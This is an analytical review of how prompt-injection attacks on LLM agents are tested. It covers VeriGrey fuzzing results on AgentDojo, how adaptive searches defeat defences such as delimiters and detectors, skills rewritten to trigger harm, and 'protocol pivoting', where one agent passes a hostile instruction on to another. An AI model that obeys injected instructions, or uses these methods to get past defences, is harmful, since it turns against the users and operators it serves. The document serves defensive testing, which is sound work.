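Zhang and colleagues ran one campaign for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with each combination of model and method. A campaign ended after 100 runs of the agent, or earlier if every attack goal had succeeded. These are the average shares of goals that succeeded at least once:

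| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The agent could obey far fewer than 70.7% of hostile replies and still produce the 70.7% figure. A campaign had 8.7 goals on average, or about 11 runs per goal. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, at least one of 11 attempts would succeed 69% of the time.

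The table also doesn't show how the three models rank in resistance, because in each test the same model wrote the attacks and ran the agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have resisted better than GPT-4.1, or it may have written weaker attacks.

AgentVigil's code wasn't public, so the researchers wrote their own black-box fuzzer, inspired by it, as the baseline. Their version keeps every rewritten reply and rewrites each one once, without AgentVigil's scoring or its UCB1 selection. It also starts from a single standard template, although AgentVigil gained most from its varied starting collection. The comparison therefore shows that VeriGrey beats a simple black-box search, but not that it beats AgentVigil.

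Tests with parts of VeriGrey removed are more informative. In the earlier comparison with GPT-4.1, removing the tool-sequence feedback lowered the success rate by 11.1 points. Removing context bridging lowered it to 44.0%. The paper reports this as a loss of 25.8 points, but its own figures differ by 26.7. Context bridging, which is how VeriGrey rewrites replies, therefore mattered more than the tool-sequence feedback. The feedback was most useful for the hardest goals, where removing it cut the success rate from 43.3% to 21.6%. Those goals usually need more steps, so a search that favours new tool sequences is more likely to reach them.

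Zhang and colleagues also ran campaigns against four defences, on 31 of the user tasks with GPT-4.1:

| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Attack goals reached, baseline | Attack goals reached, VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Mark tool output with delimiters | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
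| Stop the run if a detector flags the output | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Choose the permitted tools in advance | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

Repeating the request seems to defend well against the baseline but very poorly against VeriGrey. The detector stopped many attacks, but it also stopped a large share of ordinary work.

Choosing the tools in advance had the best balance. Before the agent reads any tool output, the model lists the tools the user's request needs, and the scaffold blocks the rest. For a request to find refund complaints, the scaffold would block `delete_ticket`. The defence can't help if the user's task already needs the tool the attacker wants, as in 17% of AgentDojo's original cases. If the user asks the agent to delete T-1042, a hostile ticket only has to make the agent delete a different one.

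The three models in these experiments are now old, but a smaller test on OpenClaw used newer ones. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that users extend with downloadable skills, each a script with a written description. Zhang and colleagues took ten skills that security scanners had flagged and let VeriGrey rewrite them, with up to 20 runs per skill. With Claude Opus 4.6, one skill caused harmful behaviour before rewriting and nine did afterwards. The number rose from one to eight with GPT-5.2 and from one to ten with Kimi K2.5. The sample is small, and the researchers chose skills whose harmful behaviour would show in the trace.

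### Fixed test sets and adaptive search

OpenClaw would have looked safe if the testers had used only the original skills. Fixed test sets such as MCPTox have the same weakness, because their attacks stay the same even when they fail. Wang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody optimised MCPTox's cases against a particular defence, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

An adaptive tester repeats the search against the defended agent, using knowledge of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On the AgentDojo benchmark, they tested two defences that use delimiters or repeat the user's request. The benchmark's fixed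 attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these defences, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

Three of the defences appear in several studies, which used different degrees of adaptation:

| Defence | AgentVigil: attacks developed without the defence | VeriGrey: search against the defended agent | Nasr and colleagues: search adapted to the defence |
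|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request | 12% | 65.2% | Above 95% |
| Delimiters | 49% | 67.6% | Above 95% |
| Protect AI's detector | 25% | 21.6% | Above 90% |

The studies used different models, budgets and ways of counting success, so only the large differences in their results are informative. The detector's row suggests that feedback from the defence helps attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detector's confidence score, which showed when an attack was close to passing, while VeriGrey had no such score. An outside attacker may not have one either, but anyone can download an open detector and practise on it.

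Automated search can also miss attacks that people find. On a selected group of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a public competition together succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with the combined results of more than 500 people.

Later results are more mixed. Hofer and colleagues used a search called TAP, in which one language model writes attacks and another rates, from 1 to 10, how likely the agent seems to comply. These ratings guide the search, but AgentDojo's state checks determine whether an attack succeeded. Across 80 pairs of tasks, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but in only about 5% on GPT-5.

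GPT-5's rate was 30% when a pair counted as broken if any of four attempts worked. Four attempts with an average success rate of 5% could break at most 20% of pairs, so the 5% and 30% figures probably count success differently. The result still depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows, so a published attack rate is hard to interpret without that number.

Attacks optimised on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. A tester who wants to avoid a long search on the deployed model therefore can't simply search on a smaller one and reuse the attacks. The attacking model also matters because some models refuse to write hostile text, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did for VIPER-MCP.

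*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) helps separate these effects by testing each defence against a fixed attack, an attack refined over up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent, and an attack refined on a different agent. The paper also cites earlier work that evaluated eight injection defences and bypassed all of them.

For the support desk, a fixed set of attacks is still the right tool for routine checks. It takes little effort to run, and because the attacks don't change, a higher failure rate after an update suggests that the update caused it. But passing it isn't evidence that the agent can withstand an attacker who keeps trying. Before the operator relies on a defence, the tester should search for attacks that work against the complete defended agent and report the number of attempts. The tester can then add any successful attacks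 to the fixed set.

The test set should also include harmless instructions in tool results. A customer may write "please reply by email", and an agent that ignores every instruction it reads would miss that request. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties and has longer tasks than those in fixed test settings.

### Instructions passed from agent to agent

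A message from a peer agent is harder to judge than a tool result, because following a peer's request may be the agent's job. The support-desk agent can treat a customer's ticket purely as information, but it can't do the same with a task from the billing agent.

In October 2026, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reported on attacks that exploit this trust. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, demonstrated them on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, a French government digital service and the US federal government. One agent reads content containing a hostile instruction and passes the instruction on as an ordinary task. The next agent trusts the first and carries out a request that it might have refused from an outsider. In some cases, this made a server send requests to internal addresses that the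 attacker couldn't reach directly.

Mohiuddin calls the technique "protocol pivoting" because the instruction enters through one communication system and then exploits the trust built into another. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection. His description fits the mechanism, but the extra step matters for testing because a test that delivers hostile text only to the first agent and checks only that agent's tools would miss the harm at the second agent.

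iXBT gives severity scores for two of the vulnerabilities. Rapid7's scored 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September. The one in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases scored 8. Its web client followed redirects to internal addresses without properly checking where they led, and Google now restricts which addresses the client can reach. A direct test of the tool server could find this coding flaw without any agents. The scores don't measure how often an agent passes on a hostile instruction.

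A tester can measure each step separately. In the running example, the harness would first give the billing agent a hostile ticket and record whether the ticket's instruction appears in that agent's next `SendMessage` request. It would then replace the billing agent with a scripted peer that always sends the instruction, and count how often the support-desk agent obeys. Finally, it would send the same words to the support-desk agent from an outside account.

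Suppose the billing agent passes the instruction on in 20% of runs, and the support-desk agent obeys it 30% of the time when it comes from the billing agent but only 2% of the time when it comes from outside. The full attack then works in about 6% of runs, three times the rate of the direct one. The difference between 30% and 2% shows that whether the support-desk agent obeys depends on who sent the request. A suitable fix would be to require the user to confirm every deletion, whichever agent asks for it. The tester can use the scripted peer to check that the scaffold blocks `delete_ticket` when the model calls it without the user's confirmation.
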